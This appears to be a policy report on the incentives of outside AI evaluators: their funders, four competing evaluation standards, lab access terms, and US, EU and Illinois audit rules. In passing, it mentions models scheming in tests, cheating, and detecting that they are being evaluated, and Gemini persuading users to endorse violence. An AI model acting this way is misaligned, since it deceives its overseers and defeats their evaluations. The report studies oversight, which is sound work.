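Funders help determine which evaluators can afford to refuse a lab's money. METR's supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Because it has so many funders, METR does not have to please any one of them to survive, whereas a newer or less famous evaluator may rely on one or two.

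The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits of labs and helps develop standards for those audits. Kahn reports that by January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million target. Its donors include the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving and the AI Underwriting Company, a specialised insurer that writes AI standards itself. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, said the insurer values audits as a way to check compliance with those standards. AVERI has also taken donations from current and former lab employees below executive level, but it does not plan to carry out audits, so it has no audit contracts for a lab to withhold.

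An insurer has a good reason to want accurate audits, since it pays when an insured model causes damage. It also has a reason to want audits that use its own standard, even if another is stricter. These two motives could conflict, though the gift doesn't show that AVERI favours the insurer's standard.

It is harder to say whether funders reward strictness or adoption by labs. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations from entrepreneurs, seems to value influence on both labs and law. It supported a $500,000 grant to FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. FAR.AI had found that Google's Gemini would, when asked, try to persuade users to endorse mass violence. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own tests for manipulation and reduced Gemini's compliance with such requests by more than 50 percentage points. The grant pays for further tests that would help the EU's AI Office enforce its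 rules.

METR appealed to a similar motive when it told potential donors that each main line of its work would feed into risk management at companies and risk tracking by governments. Donors reasonably want this, because a test can't protect anyone unless it is used. But if they judge an evaluator by how much its work is used, they give the labs some power over its funding. Labs can make the work look unsuccessful by ignoring it, and the evaluator can avoid that by proposing only work the labs will accept. The FAR.AI grant is less vulnerable to this because a regulator can use the tests even if the labs dislike them.

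These are only two examples, and a funder could avoid the problem by paying for a demanding test before any lab had agreed to it. Finding out what funders reward in general would require comparing the proposals they accepted with the ones they turned down.

Another conflict arises when funders support both evaluators and the groups that lobby for mandatory evaluation. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht says that many prominent evaluators share funders with supposedly independent policy organisations. When those organisations call for more evaluation, they are in effect arguing for the evaluators' continued funding. Leicht also gives the example of Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft SB-1047, a California AI safety bill, while involved in Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. Hendrycks eventually resolved the conflict, but Leicht thinks it had already reduced political support for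 the bill.

This conflict need not weaken standards. A funder that believes AI is dangerous could pay for both the tests and the campaign to require them, and its money would tend to favour more testing. But the conflict does damage evaluators' credibility. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, even though METR refuses the labs' money. If policymakers believe such criticism, they may discount a strict evaluator's findings as readily as a lenient one's, and labs then benefit less from strict evaluation.

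Leicht proposes separating the people who carry out evaluations from those who campaign to require them. Evaluators would become ordinary for-profit companies with less attachment to the cause, and government institutes or civil society groups would hire them. If labs hired them instead, the change would replace a political conflict of interest with a commercial one.

### Incentives to report alarming results

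So far the pressure on evaluators has mostly favoured leniency. Leicht argues that it can also favour alarming results, especially about capabilities (what a model can do). A frightening new ability attracts the press, founders and social media. Evidence about propensities (what a model is likely to do in ordinary use) gets less attention because it is harder to explain. A model that schemes in 1% of tests makes almost as good a headline as one that schemes in 50%, so evaluators gain little publicity from measuring the difference.

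Developers can benefit when an evaluator finds a dangerous capability, because a model that is dangerously good at hacking is also very capable. Leicht says that labs can promote such findings through the access they give evaluators and the results they feature when they release a model. METR's report on Anthropic partly fits this description. Anthropic apparently crossed a threshold in its own safety policy, which is awkward for the company, but an investor could read the report as good news about its research.

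A standard can produce alarming results without being strict. If it requires only that findings be published, a lab could release a model the day after an evaluator publishes an alarming finding about it. Both might be satisfied with this, since the evaluator gets attention and the lab gets a reputation for powerful models. Leicht fears that if alarms repeatedly have no consequences, everyone will learn to ignore them.

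Leicht wrote when OpenAI's o1 was new, and events since then have weakened part of the argument. In June 2026, concerns about cyberattacks delayed both Fable and GPT-5.6, so evidence of a dangerous ability can now cost a lab weeks of sales. A lab that once welcomed alarming results may come to prefer reassuring ones, and its influence over evaluators would then favour reassuring findings. Evaluators have also broadened their work. METR says it has more recently studied whether agents might take actions no human intended, which is closer to the propensity research Leicht wanted.

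Leicht also wants evaluations to lead to clear recommendations, ranging from releasing a model without limits to not releasing it at all. This would make it harder for a lab to enjoy the publicity and ignore the danger. But an evaluator that depends on a lab's goodwill would then sometimes have to tell the lab not to release a product, which would give the lab a much stronger reason not to invite the evaluator back. Leicht allows for someone else to make the recommendation, which would spare the evaluator some of that pressure.

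## Four competing standards for outside evaluation of AI models

An evaluator can refuse a lab's poor terms more easily if other evaluators would refuse them too, and a written minimum standard helps evaluators do this. Between August 2025 and July 2026, evaluators, labs, governments and advocates of auditing each published a document on how outsiders should assess AI models. The four documents cover different parts of the job, so they only partly compete.

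### Who wrote the documents and who pays the authors

The evaluators' document is AEF-1, or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations. Its first version dates from December 2025. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* lists speakers from Transluce, METR, SecureBio, RAND and AVERI, among others, for the network's launch in San Diego. AEF-1's first-named author, Conrad Stosz, works at Transluce and is a former acting director of the American government's testing centre.

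Most of these organisations are nonprofits. METR takes no payment from labs, while SecureBio, which helped to develop AEF-1, asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and discloses this in its public reports. All of them would gain from rules that gave evaluators more time and access, so they have a stake in AEF-1, though their interest mostly favours thorough testing.

The labs' account, the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments*, appeared first, in August 2025. The Forum, which its member companies fund, says the report describes what they do or have considered "rather than prescribed standards", so it sets no rules for a lab to break. It belongs in this comparison because a lab could still cite it as evidence that its own arrangements are normal.

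In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes funded by their governments, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance builds on NIST's draft on automated tests and is meant for outside evaluators, including new ones.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed the most ambitious scheme, a set of four AI Assurance Levels. Miles Brundage founded AVERI, the auditing nonprofit whose donors include a specialised AI insurer. Two of the paper's 48 authors work for that insurer, and others work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and several universities. Not every author endorses every claim. Stosz worked on both this paper and AEF-1, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been written independently.

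### What each document asks for

The table covers only the lower two AI Assurance Levels (AALs), because the higher two were not feasible when the paper came out.

| | AEF-1 | Frontier Model Forum report | Institutes' guidance | AAL-1 and AAL-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Independent evaluators | Industry group | Government institutes | AVERI and many others |
| Main funding | Donors, some fees | Labs | Governments | Varied; AVERI has donors |
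| Access | Open-ended queries at least, ideally the model's internals | Minimum information necessary | Not covered | AAL-1: queries with safety filters off. AAL-2: also internal records and wider staff interviews |
| Time | Often at least 20 business days | No set period | Not covered | AAL-1: usually a few weeks. AAL-2: months |
| Conflicts of interest | Disclosure; no pay that depends on results | No disclosure rule | Not covered | AAL-1: disclosure. AAL-2: also cooling-off periods and varied income |
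| Publication | Evaluator controls how it presents results | No duty to publish | Advice on recording methods, none on who decides | Public summary or redacted report; full report for the board |
| If terms fall short | Evaluator discloses it, in SecureBio's practice | Nothing | Not covered | Auditor can claim only a lower level of confidence |

AEF-1 sets conditions for a single evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises these as enough access, computing power and time, and the freedom to choose the scope and methods and to present the results. Without this freedom, a lab could pick a test that it expects its model to pass and ask an outsider to confirm the score.

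SecureBio's published practices show how an evaluator applies AEF-1. SecureBio asks for a version of the model without safety filters, to see what the model could do if someone got around them. It tells readers which versions it received and whether its access was inadequate. The lab sees the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but it cannot remove a result just because it is unfavourable. SecureBio tells readers whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

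The Frontier Model Forum also values independence and rigour, but it lets the lab set nearly every term of the assessment. Each lab brings in assessors when it thinks testing will be most informative, and a version of the model with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful". The report even allows some of a lab's own staff to do open-ended assessments, provided they are independent enough of the teams that did the original testing.

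The Forum's report is more useful on what outside assessment can involve. An assessor might repeat a test whose result fell just short of a danger threshold. They might ask whether a test of knowledge about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only a general grasp of microbiology. Or they might ignore the lab's tests and try to break the model's safeguards with their own methods. After any of these, a lab could truthfully say that outsiders had assessed its model, though reading a lab's paperwork and attacking its safeguards provide very different evidence.

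AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are a way to show that difference. At AAL-1, the auditor typically spends a few weeks testing one system and takes the lab's statements largely at face value. This can reveal a dangerous ability that shows up in ordinary tests, but it will probably miss one that takes skill to draw out. At AAL-2, the auditor spends months repeating some of the lab's tests, interviewing staff and checking that the model being tested is the one customers use. An AAL-2 audit could therefore catch a lab that had published only its most favourable results.

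AAL-3 would add full access over several years and require someone other than the lab to pay. AAL-4 would add unannounced inspections and tamper-evident records, to detect even deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if heavy investment began soon. For the meantime, they recommended AAL-1 for leading AI systems in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

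Their higher levels examine the whole company because an accurate test of one model can still mislead. A lab may run dozens of versions, including internal ones with fewer safeguards and broader permissions than the public product. An evaluator who spends 20 days on the public version under AEF-1 could write an accurate report without ever learning of a riskier internal version.

The institutes' guidance is about sound measurement. An evaluator who keeps rewording questions until a model answers well will overestimate its ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using 70–80% of the questions to refine the method and keeping the rest for the final score. It also tells evaluators to check automated graders against human judgement and to read transcripts for signs that the model cheated or detected that it was being tested.

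The guidance excludes attempts to break safeguards, studies of uplift, tests of AI agents and tests of how a model tends to behave. It therefore excludes both tests in the earlier pathogen example, the uplift study and the month of outside attacks on the safeguards. Some of the institutes have written separately about other questions. The AI Security Institute points to a Canadian piece that argues for being as open as possible about evaluations, except for details that would help someone cause harm or spoil the test.

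### One offer under four documents

Suppose a lab offers an evaluator five days with a new model. The safety filters stay on, the lab pays a fixed fee, and its lawyers must approve the report before publication.

An evaluator following AEF-1 could accept the fee if it disclosed the payment. But five days would usually be too short, and requiring the lawyers' approval would conflict with the evaluator's control over its findings unless the lawyers could object only to confidential details. The offer also falls short of AAL-1, which calls for longer testing and the ability to switch the filters off. Neither the Frontier Model Forum's report nor the institutes' guidance rules out the offer. An evaluator could follow the institutes' guidance within five days by splitting its questions correctly, checking its graders and recording every setting.

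The Frontier Model Forum's report is clearly less demanding than AEF-1 or AAL-1. The institutes' guidance can't be ranked against these three, because it is more exacting about statistics than AEF-1 or AAL-1 but does not discuss lawyers. AEF-1 and AAL-1 are also hard to rank, because they ask for similar access and AAL-1 borrows some of its principles on independence from AEF-1. One evaluator could follow AEF-1, use the institutes' methods and produce an AAL-1 audit at the same time.

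The four documents therefore compete mainly over what counts as good enough, and a lab does not have to choose one of them as it might choose between two certificates. A lab that wants to give an evaluator five days will find the industry report the most convenient to cite. It could also cite the institutes' guidance if its audience didn't notice how little of the arrangement the guidance covers.

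None of the four standards can stop a release. AEF-1 governs the evaluation and leaves decisions about what happens next to others. Brundage and colleagues go further by proposing that certificates lapse when a system changes materially, that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a lab refuses access without a good reason, and that someone oversee the auditors. Even then, a lab that lost the auditors' favourable opinion could still sell its model.

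Adan and colleagues have a different complaint, that the organisations drafting these standards already have the resources to meet them. In a 2025 joint exercise by the institutes' network, Kenyan researchers wrote new tests on fraud and phishing and translated material into Kiswahili, the language in which the automated graders were least reliable. Singapore and Britain led the exercise, and there is no record that Kenya itself ran any tests on the models.

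An evaluator in Kenya's position could not satisfy AEF-1 through its own effort, because others control the access and computing power it lacks. This criticism is fair but doesn't justify lowering the minimum, since labs could then offer every evaluator less. Adan and colleagues instead propose that evaluators with few resources help write the rules and receive access and computing power for several years at a time.

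### SecureBio's four days with Astra

AEF-1's weakness in practice is that evaluators adopt it but labs control access. SecureBio had four business days with Astra, one fewer than OpenAI had agreed to and a fifth of the 20 that AEF-1 says are often necessary. SecureBio may well still have complied with AEF-1, because it disclosed the shortfall and "often necessary" is softer than "required".

As with Astra, SecureBio had to test OpenAI's GPT-5.5 quickly. It had access to two early versions from 2 to 9 April 2026, which is six weekdays if both ends count. SecureBio reports that OpenAI switched off the filter on biological content throughout. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of both a release candidate and a "railfree" variant of that later model. OpenAI therefore came close to meeting AEF-1 on the kind of access but fell well short on time.

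One plausible reason for the difference is that switching off a filter has little downside for a lab that trusts the evaluator, whereas 16 more business days of testing could delay a product by three weeks. The fee is probably a minor consideration. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. If Anthropic spreads its planned $1 billion for evaluation evenly over five years, it could pay for up to 200 AAL-2 audits a year.

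SecureBio's disclosure lets customers who read it give the evidence less weight because of the short testing time. OpenAI's safety overview for the model refers to a programme of "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing", meaning attempts to get around the safeguards, which could describe a four-day test or a 20-day one. An evaluator that had never adopted AEF-1 might have left out how long it had tested the model, and its report might then have looked more reassuring.

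### Who decides what evaluators publish

METR also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but with less control over publication than SecureBio's practices call for. METR (2026) explains that it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post because METR had received sensitive information. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a railfree version, and the raw text of the model's reasoning, and updated its answers to questions METR had asked for an earlier risk report.

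METR may have accepted the approval clause to get this information. That could be a good decision, because the raw reasoning can show whether a model is planning to cheat. But a communications team's job is to protect the company's reputation, and requiring its approval is hard to reconcile with AEF-1's principle that evaluators control how they present their results. METR disclosed the clause at the top of the post, but readers still cannot know what the post would have contained without it.

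Anthropic has different terms with the American government's centre, Accenture and METR. Its arrangement with Accenture meets some of the principles that Brundage and colleagues set out in *Frontier AI Auditing*, but not others. Auditors in other fields often have to keep any one client below 10% or 15% of their annual fees, and Anthropic would fall far below that at Accenture. However, Brundage and colleagues want a strict boundary between auditing a company and doing other business with it, and Accenture's commercial partnership with Anthropic crosses that boundary. They also hoped for progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to labs paying their auditors, but Anthropic still pays Accenture itself.

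METR's arrangement, which gives Anthropic no veto over findings about risks, is closer to AEF-1. METR's access may also be deep enough for an AAL-2 audit if that access lasts for months. A lab without a veto may still redact confidential details, as Anthropic did in METR's study of the company's research.

Freedom to publish is also less useful if the lab controls the evidence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that contracts settle access, the handling of information, conflicts of interest and legal protection for evaluators before work begins. A lab may reasonably restrict copies that leave the building, but if it can also decide which notes evaluators keep, they may be unable to support findings they are free to publish. The same paper suggests rotating evaluators, because people who share an office with a lab's staff for years may grow reluctant to criticise them.

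OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are harder to classify. *Frontier AI Auditing* has authors at Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, and the latter two also helped launch the AI Evaluator Forum. OpenAI is unlikely to have chosen these groups if it wanted undemanding assessors. But the agreements fall short of both Altman's promise of employee-level access and METR's October plan.

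A lab can therefore choose a strict assessor without accepting that assessor's standard. In Akash's scenario, the labs turned to a consulting company with weaker rules. OpenAI has instead hired some of the people who wrote the stricter rules, on lighter terms than they had asked for. This may be better for safety, because skilled evaluators can find a lot even with limited access.

### Which way the labs have moved

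So far, the labs have mostly set their own terms. OpenAI has even issued guidance for evaluators, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which covers how to assess a model's capabilities and safeguards. Guidance from a lab to its own evaluators could make evaluations more consistent, but the lab could also use it to define a good evaluation as one that fits its release schedule.

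Labs have come closest to the stricter documents on depth of access. OpenAI has let evaluators test models without their usual safeguards, and Anthropic has given outsiders access to its internal systems. Both go beyond the minimum access that the Frontier Model Forum describes. The record on publication is mixed. METR's work with OpenAI in June was subject to an approval clause, but Anthropic had no veto over METR's findings in October. SecureBio's experience suggests that labs are least generous with time, which is also likely to be the hardest thing for them to give when they are racing to release a model.

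These cases come from two labs and a handful of well-known evaluators. Google, Meta and xAI may offer better or worse terms. Brundage and colleagues note that most contracts for outside assessment are confidential and individually negotiated, and that labs sometimes don't disclose who the evaluators are. The cases that become public probably differ from the rest, because an evaluator that has adopted AEF-1 reports its missing days, while a less strict evaluator has no reason to count them.

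METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* describes its joint evaluations with labs as partly a way to try out arrangements for outside testing, so their terms may be a poor guide to what labs eventually adopt. The fall from six weekdays for GPT-5.5 to four for Astra is weak evidence of a downward trend because it covers only two models and one evaluator.

Short tests also don't show that a weaker standard displaced a stricter one. OpenAI might have given SecureBio four days because it had a launch date to meet, and it could have done the same if AEF-1 had been the only standard. Evidence of displacement would be a lab rejecting AEF-1's terms and citing the Frontier Model Forum's report as its reason, or replacing a strict evaluator with one that asked for less time.

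## Laws and agreements that let labs pick a standard or an auditor

A lab that ignores AEF-1 or the AI Assurance Levels risks little more than its reputation. A law can give labs a stronger reason to follow a recognised standard by protecting those that do from fines or lawsuits. Legislators often name several acceptable standards, or set criteria for one, and let the company choose.

Letting a lab choose among standards does no harm if they all meet the same minimum. For example, two standards might both require outsiders to spend a month attacking a model's safeguards and differ only in their paperwork. The lab would pick the one with easier forms, and the public would lose nothing. But if one standard requires a month and the other a week, and both bring the same legal protection, the law gives the lab no reason to choose the longer test.

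In the earlier example with invented numbers, the lab gained 10 from strict standard A and 20 from lenient standard B. Suppose a law now protects the lab from fines if it follows either standard, and the lab values that protection at 30. The gains rise to 40 and 50, so the lab still chooses B. If the law offered protection only for following A, the lab would gain 40 from A and 20 from B, and would switch to A. A law that accepts either standard may also improve B's reputation, because customers who doubted B might trust it once a legislature has named it.

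Much therefore depends on who checks that the options are equally strict. A regulator can approve each option in advance or review the lab's conduct afterwards, or the law can leave the question to the courts.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act lets companies comply through an approved code, official standards or "other adequate means", and it applies both kinds of regulatory check to these options. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the code, with more than 1,400 participants, according to the European Commission. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025) describes the code as a tool for companies to use while outside bodies develop the technical standards.

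Most of the leading labs have chosen the code. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, that have signed all three chapters. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign in July 2025 and is not on the list. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025).

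The Commission disagrees and says the code adds no duties to those in the Act. If so, Meta's refusal has not reduced its legal duties, and it has probably added to its paperwork. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), a company outside the code must report its measures to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, and explain how they satisfy the Act. It can do this with a gap analysis, which compares its measures with the code's. The company may also face more requests for information and for access to test its models.

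These rules make the code a benchmark even for companies that reject it. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

For the first year, until August 2026, the office also treated signers that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Digital Watch Observatory's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that two lawyers at the firm William Fry questioned how voluntary the code really was. That is a fair complaint for a company that dislikes the code, but the incentives are reassuring for someone worried about a race to the bottom, because they favour the option that regulators have already examined.

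A signer can withdraw at any time, and the Commission will invite signers to sign each updated version, so the people who revise the code have some reason to avoid demands that would drive labs away. But a lab that left would still have to explain its own measures to the AI Office, so it would gain less by leaving than by abandoning a purely voluntary standard. The official standards are a bigger uncertainty. If they turn out weaker than the code and the Commission accepts them anyway, labs could move to them without losing any legal protection.

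The legal floor also depends on enforcement, which is only four months old. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Some covered security, monitoring after release and independent outside evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

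*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as test results. This weakness affects every option open to a lab. A lab could sign the strictest code available and test half-heartedly, and the AI Office might not find out unless it tested the model itself. The Commission does still question labs after they sign. In November it pressed two signers, OpenAI and Anthropic, for more details about recent safety incidents.

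### Texas's defence and the federal routes

Texas gives companies a much looser choice of standards. Its AI law took effect in January 2026 and covers anyone who develops or deploys an AI system there, so most of the companies it affects are not labs. The law bans certain harmful uses, such as AI intended to encourage self-harm. It also offers a defence for companies that substantially comply with the latest version of NIST's risk-management profile for generative AI or "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025).

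Lawyers disagree about how far the defence reaches. DLA Piper presents compliance with a framework as enough on its own. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* treats compliance as a condition that applies when a company has discovered its own violation, for example through testing or a risk review. The narrower reading fits the quoted clause better, because the clause ends with "an internal review process", which seems to describe how the company found the violation.

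On either reading, the quoted defence does not require the other framework to be as strict as NIST's, and it does not name a body to decide which frameworks count as recognised. A company could probably cite a purely procedural standard such as ISO/IEC 42001. A court might reject a weak framework, but only after the state sued. The damage to AI safety is probably small, because the Texas law is not mainly about catastrophic risk. The same wording would be more worrying in a law about pathogens or loss of control.

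California and Illinois set a minimum for the standards they let labs choose from. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency at the leading labs, lets the state designate federal rules or guidance that a lab can follow instead of the state's requirements for reporting serious incidents. The federal requirements must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter.

Illinois extends this idea to all of SB 315, its law on the leading labs. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, lets a lab comply by following a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document. To qualify, the federal text must match or exceed Illinois's requirements on incident reporting and independent audits, and address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way.

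Reporting deadlines show how such a floor works. California generally gives a lab 15 days to report a serious incident, and Illinois gives it 72 hours. A federal rule with a 15-day deadline could satisfy California, but Illinois officials would struggle to call that equivalent to 72 hours. It would be less clear whether a four-day deadline qualified. The phrase "substantially equivalent" leaves room for judgement, and officials who wanted to please the industry or Washington could interpret it loosely.

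A lab that declares it is taking the federal route to protection under the Illinois law violates that law if it then fails to meet the federal standard, even if the federal text is only guidance.

### Why legislators offer a choice

A single mandatory standard would prevent labs from shopping around, but it could also force every lab to make the same mistake. Methods for testing AI are still changing, and National Law Review points out that a law prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete. A menu of standards lets experts revise one option without waiting for a legislature. For example, the AI Office will review the EU code at least every two years and can propose a streamlined way to update it.

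The Texas defence refers to the latest version of NIST's profile, so NIST could make the defence stricter or laxer without any vote in Texas. NIST's AI work already follows the administration's priorities, so a future version might reflect politics as much as new evidence.

Menus also reduce duplicated work. Describing the same incident on a different form for each state would do little to make a lab safer. Less paperwork could reduce crowding out.

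All these benefits are compatible with a common floor. But somebody has to judge whether different methods protect equally well, and that takes staff and expertise. A regulator short of both may compare everything with the option it knows best. The EU's "other adequate means" could then amount to following the code, and a lab with a better method would struggle to get credit for it. That would lose some of the flexibility, but in a law about catastrophic risk it would do less damage than Texas's approach.

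### The White House accord

The September accord with President Trump, formally the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, leaves even more up to the labs. All five leading labs and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

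The one-page accord has four layers. Each company is to monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and to have an internal team check that this monitoring works. The third layer is the outside auditor, and the fourth is an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

According to CNA (2026), the deadlines set on 3 December also give each company until 31 December 2026 to form its internal team and announce a process for putting controls in place. The companies will "aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance with the accord by 31 January 2027, when the minimum standards are due.

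The companies write the standards. They have agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). But the minimum standards due in January are internal, and the December announcement doesn't require them to match, so six companies could meet the deadline with six different minimums.

A joint standard would be harder for one lab to undercut, but if it needed every signer's agreement, the most reluctant company could weaken it for everyone. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that the labs' meetings may raise antitrust concerns about collusion, and plaintiffs have already sued over the labs' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A lab's lawyers might accept a shared method for measuring risk much more readily than a shared rule about when to delay a product.

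The accord sets no penalty for a company that misses a deadline or fails its audit. Trump called it "morally binding", but no federal agency has the job of supervising it. A committee of the audited company's own board is supposed to make sure that problems are fixed. The White House can pressure a lab in other ways, as it did in June when it delayed GPT-5.6, but the accord does not tie such measures to a failed audit.

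Meta refused the EU code and signed the accord. This fits the idea that labs prefer lighter commitments, since the code is detailed and helps companies show that they comply with binding law, while the accord is a single page without penalties. But Meta is only one company, and it may have expected worse consequences from declining a president's invitation than from declining the Commission's. Meta also remains subject to the AI Act, as the accord has not replaced the EU's rules for any signer.

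The accord could matter more later, because it leaves open turning its measures into law "over time". That would set a minimum standard for labs, but the standard could be low if legislators copied whatever the companies had written by then.

### State audit rules

Illinois has gone further by requiring outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first American law to require such audits of large AI developers. The law applies to labs that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and whose models exceed a set amount of training computation. Annual audits begin in 2028.

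| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Required every year from 2028 | Not required | Not required | Promised; auditor due by 31 December 2026 |
| Who chooses the auditor | The lab | No audit duty | No audit duty | The lab |
| What the auditor checks | Compliance with the law, including the lab's own safety framework | No audit duty | No audit duty | Whether the lab's controls work |
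| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |

California and New York require a lab to describe how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but a lab could comply by describing a modest arrangement. New York's legislature had passed an audit requirement like Illinois's. According to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, that requirement was dropped from the law after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced. Companies can therefore weaken a standard by lobbying before it takes effect, even when they have no rival standard to move to.

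In Illinois, the lab hires and pays its auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the results. The auditor must have experience with experts in the safety of advanced models, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The engrossed bill's definitions do not include "financial interest". Owning shares would presumably count, but it is less clear whether Accenture could audit Anthropic while earning money from installing Claude for its clients.

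The lab also writes much of the standard. Its safety framework must cover ten subjects, including how it defines dangerous capabilities, tests for them and uses outside assessors, but the law leaves the thresholds and the amount of testing to the lab. If one lab promises a month of outside attacks on its safeguards and another promises a week, both can pass by keeping their promises. A lab that promises a month and manages three weeks could receive a worse report than the lab that did one week as promised. The audit makes labs more likely to keep their promises, but it could also discourage them from making ambitious ones.

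Publicity partly counteracts this. A lab must publish its framework and, within 30 days of any material change, the new version and a justification. It must also publish a summary of the audit and a redacted copy of the report. A lab that cut its testing from a month to a week would have to disclose the change publicly. The fines are a much weaker deterrent, since $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any lab that must be audited.

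Auditors have some freedom too. SB 315 requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the field has not settled on any for advanced AI. One auditor might adopt the methods of AAL-2 and repeat some of the lab's tests, while another might mostly read documents. A lab that wanted an easy audit could look for the second kind. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first, because traditional auditors often lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers often lack audit experience. A shortage of auditors would limit how much a lab could shop around and might help a strict auditor insist on good terms. But it could also lead officials to tolerate weak audits so that labs can comply at all.

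In the autumn of 2026, California adopted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. Validation can keep incompetent auditors off the market, but if it checks only their qualifications, a lab could still choose the most lenient of those who pass. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would override state audit rules such as Illinois's. But the act would also set minimum requirements for the labs' own frameworks, so an auditor would no longer have to accept whatever the lab had written.

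## Industries in which firms chose their own raters, inspectors or regulators

Illinois's audits do not begin until 2028, so nobody can yet measure whether labs that pick their own auditors pick lenient ones. Bond issuers, car owners and banks have had a similar choice for decades, and economists have studied the results.

### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, on a scale from AAA down to D. Many pension funds and insurers are allowed to hold only bonds rated in the upper part of the scale, called investment grade. Investors paid for ratings until the early 1970s, when the agencies began charging the companies that issue the bonds. This was about when cheap photocopying made ratings easy to share. In 2008 Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged up to 0.0425% of the value of most bonds, or up to $212,500 for a $500 million bond.

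Accuracy in credit ratings has "surprisingly few friends", in a phrase quoted in Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*. An issuer wants a high rating because it makes borrowing cheaper. An investor deciding whether to buy a bond wants an accurate rating, but one who already owns it may fear a downgrade.

S&P and Moody's long dominated the credit rating business. Then a third agency, Fitch, expanded through mergers. Its share of bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to study how S&P and Moody's reacted to a stronger rival between 1995 and 2006.

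When Fitch's share of an industry's ratings rose by 14 percentage points (one standard deviation), the two older agencies gave about one company in five a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A−. The estimate drops to one in nine when Becker and Milbourn follow the same companies over time and allow for changes in their finances. Ratings rose more for companies with a lot of debt, which gain most from a good rating.

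Higher ratings could have meant that companies had become safer, so Becker and Milbourn also checked how informative the ratings were. Investors demand higher returns on riskier bonds, and in about 110,000 bond trades the link between ratings and returns was a third weaker where Fitch's share was high. Ratings were also worse at predicting default where Fitch's share was higher. Companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade when Fitch had about 13% of the market, but only 2.2 times as likely when it had about 31%.

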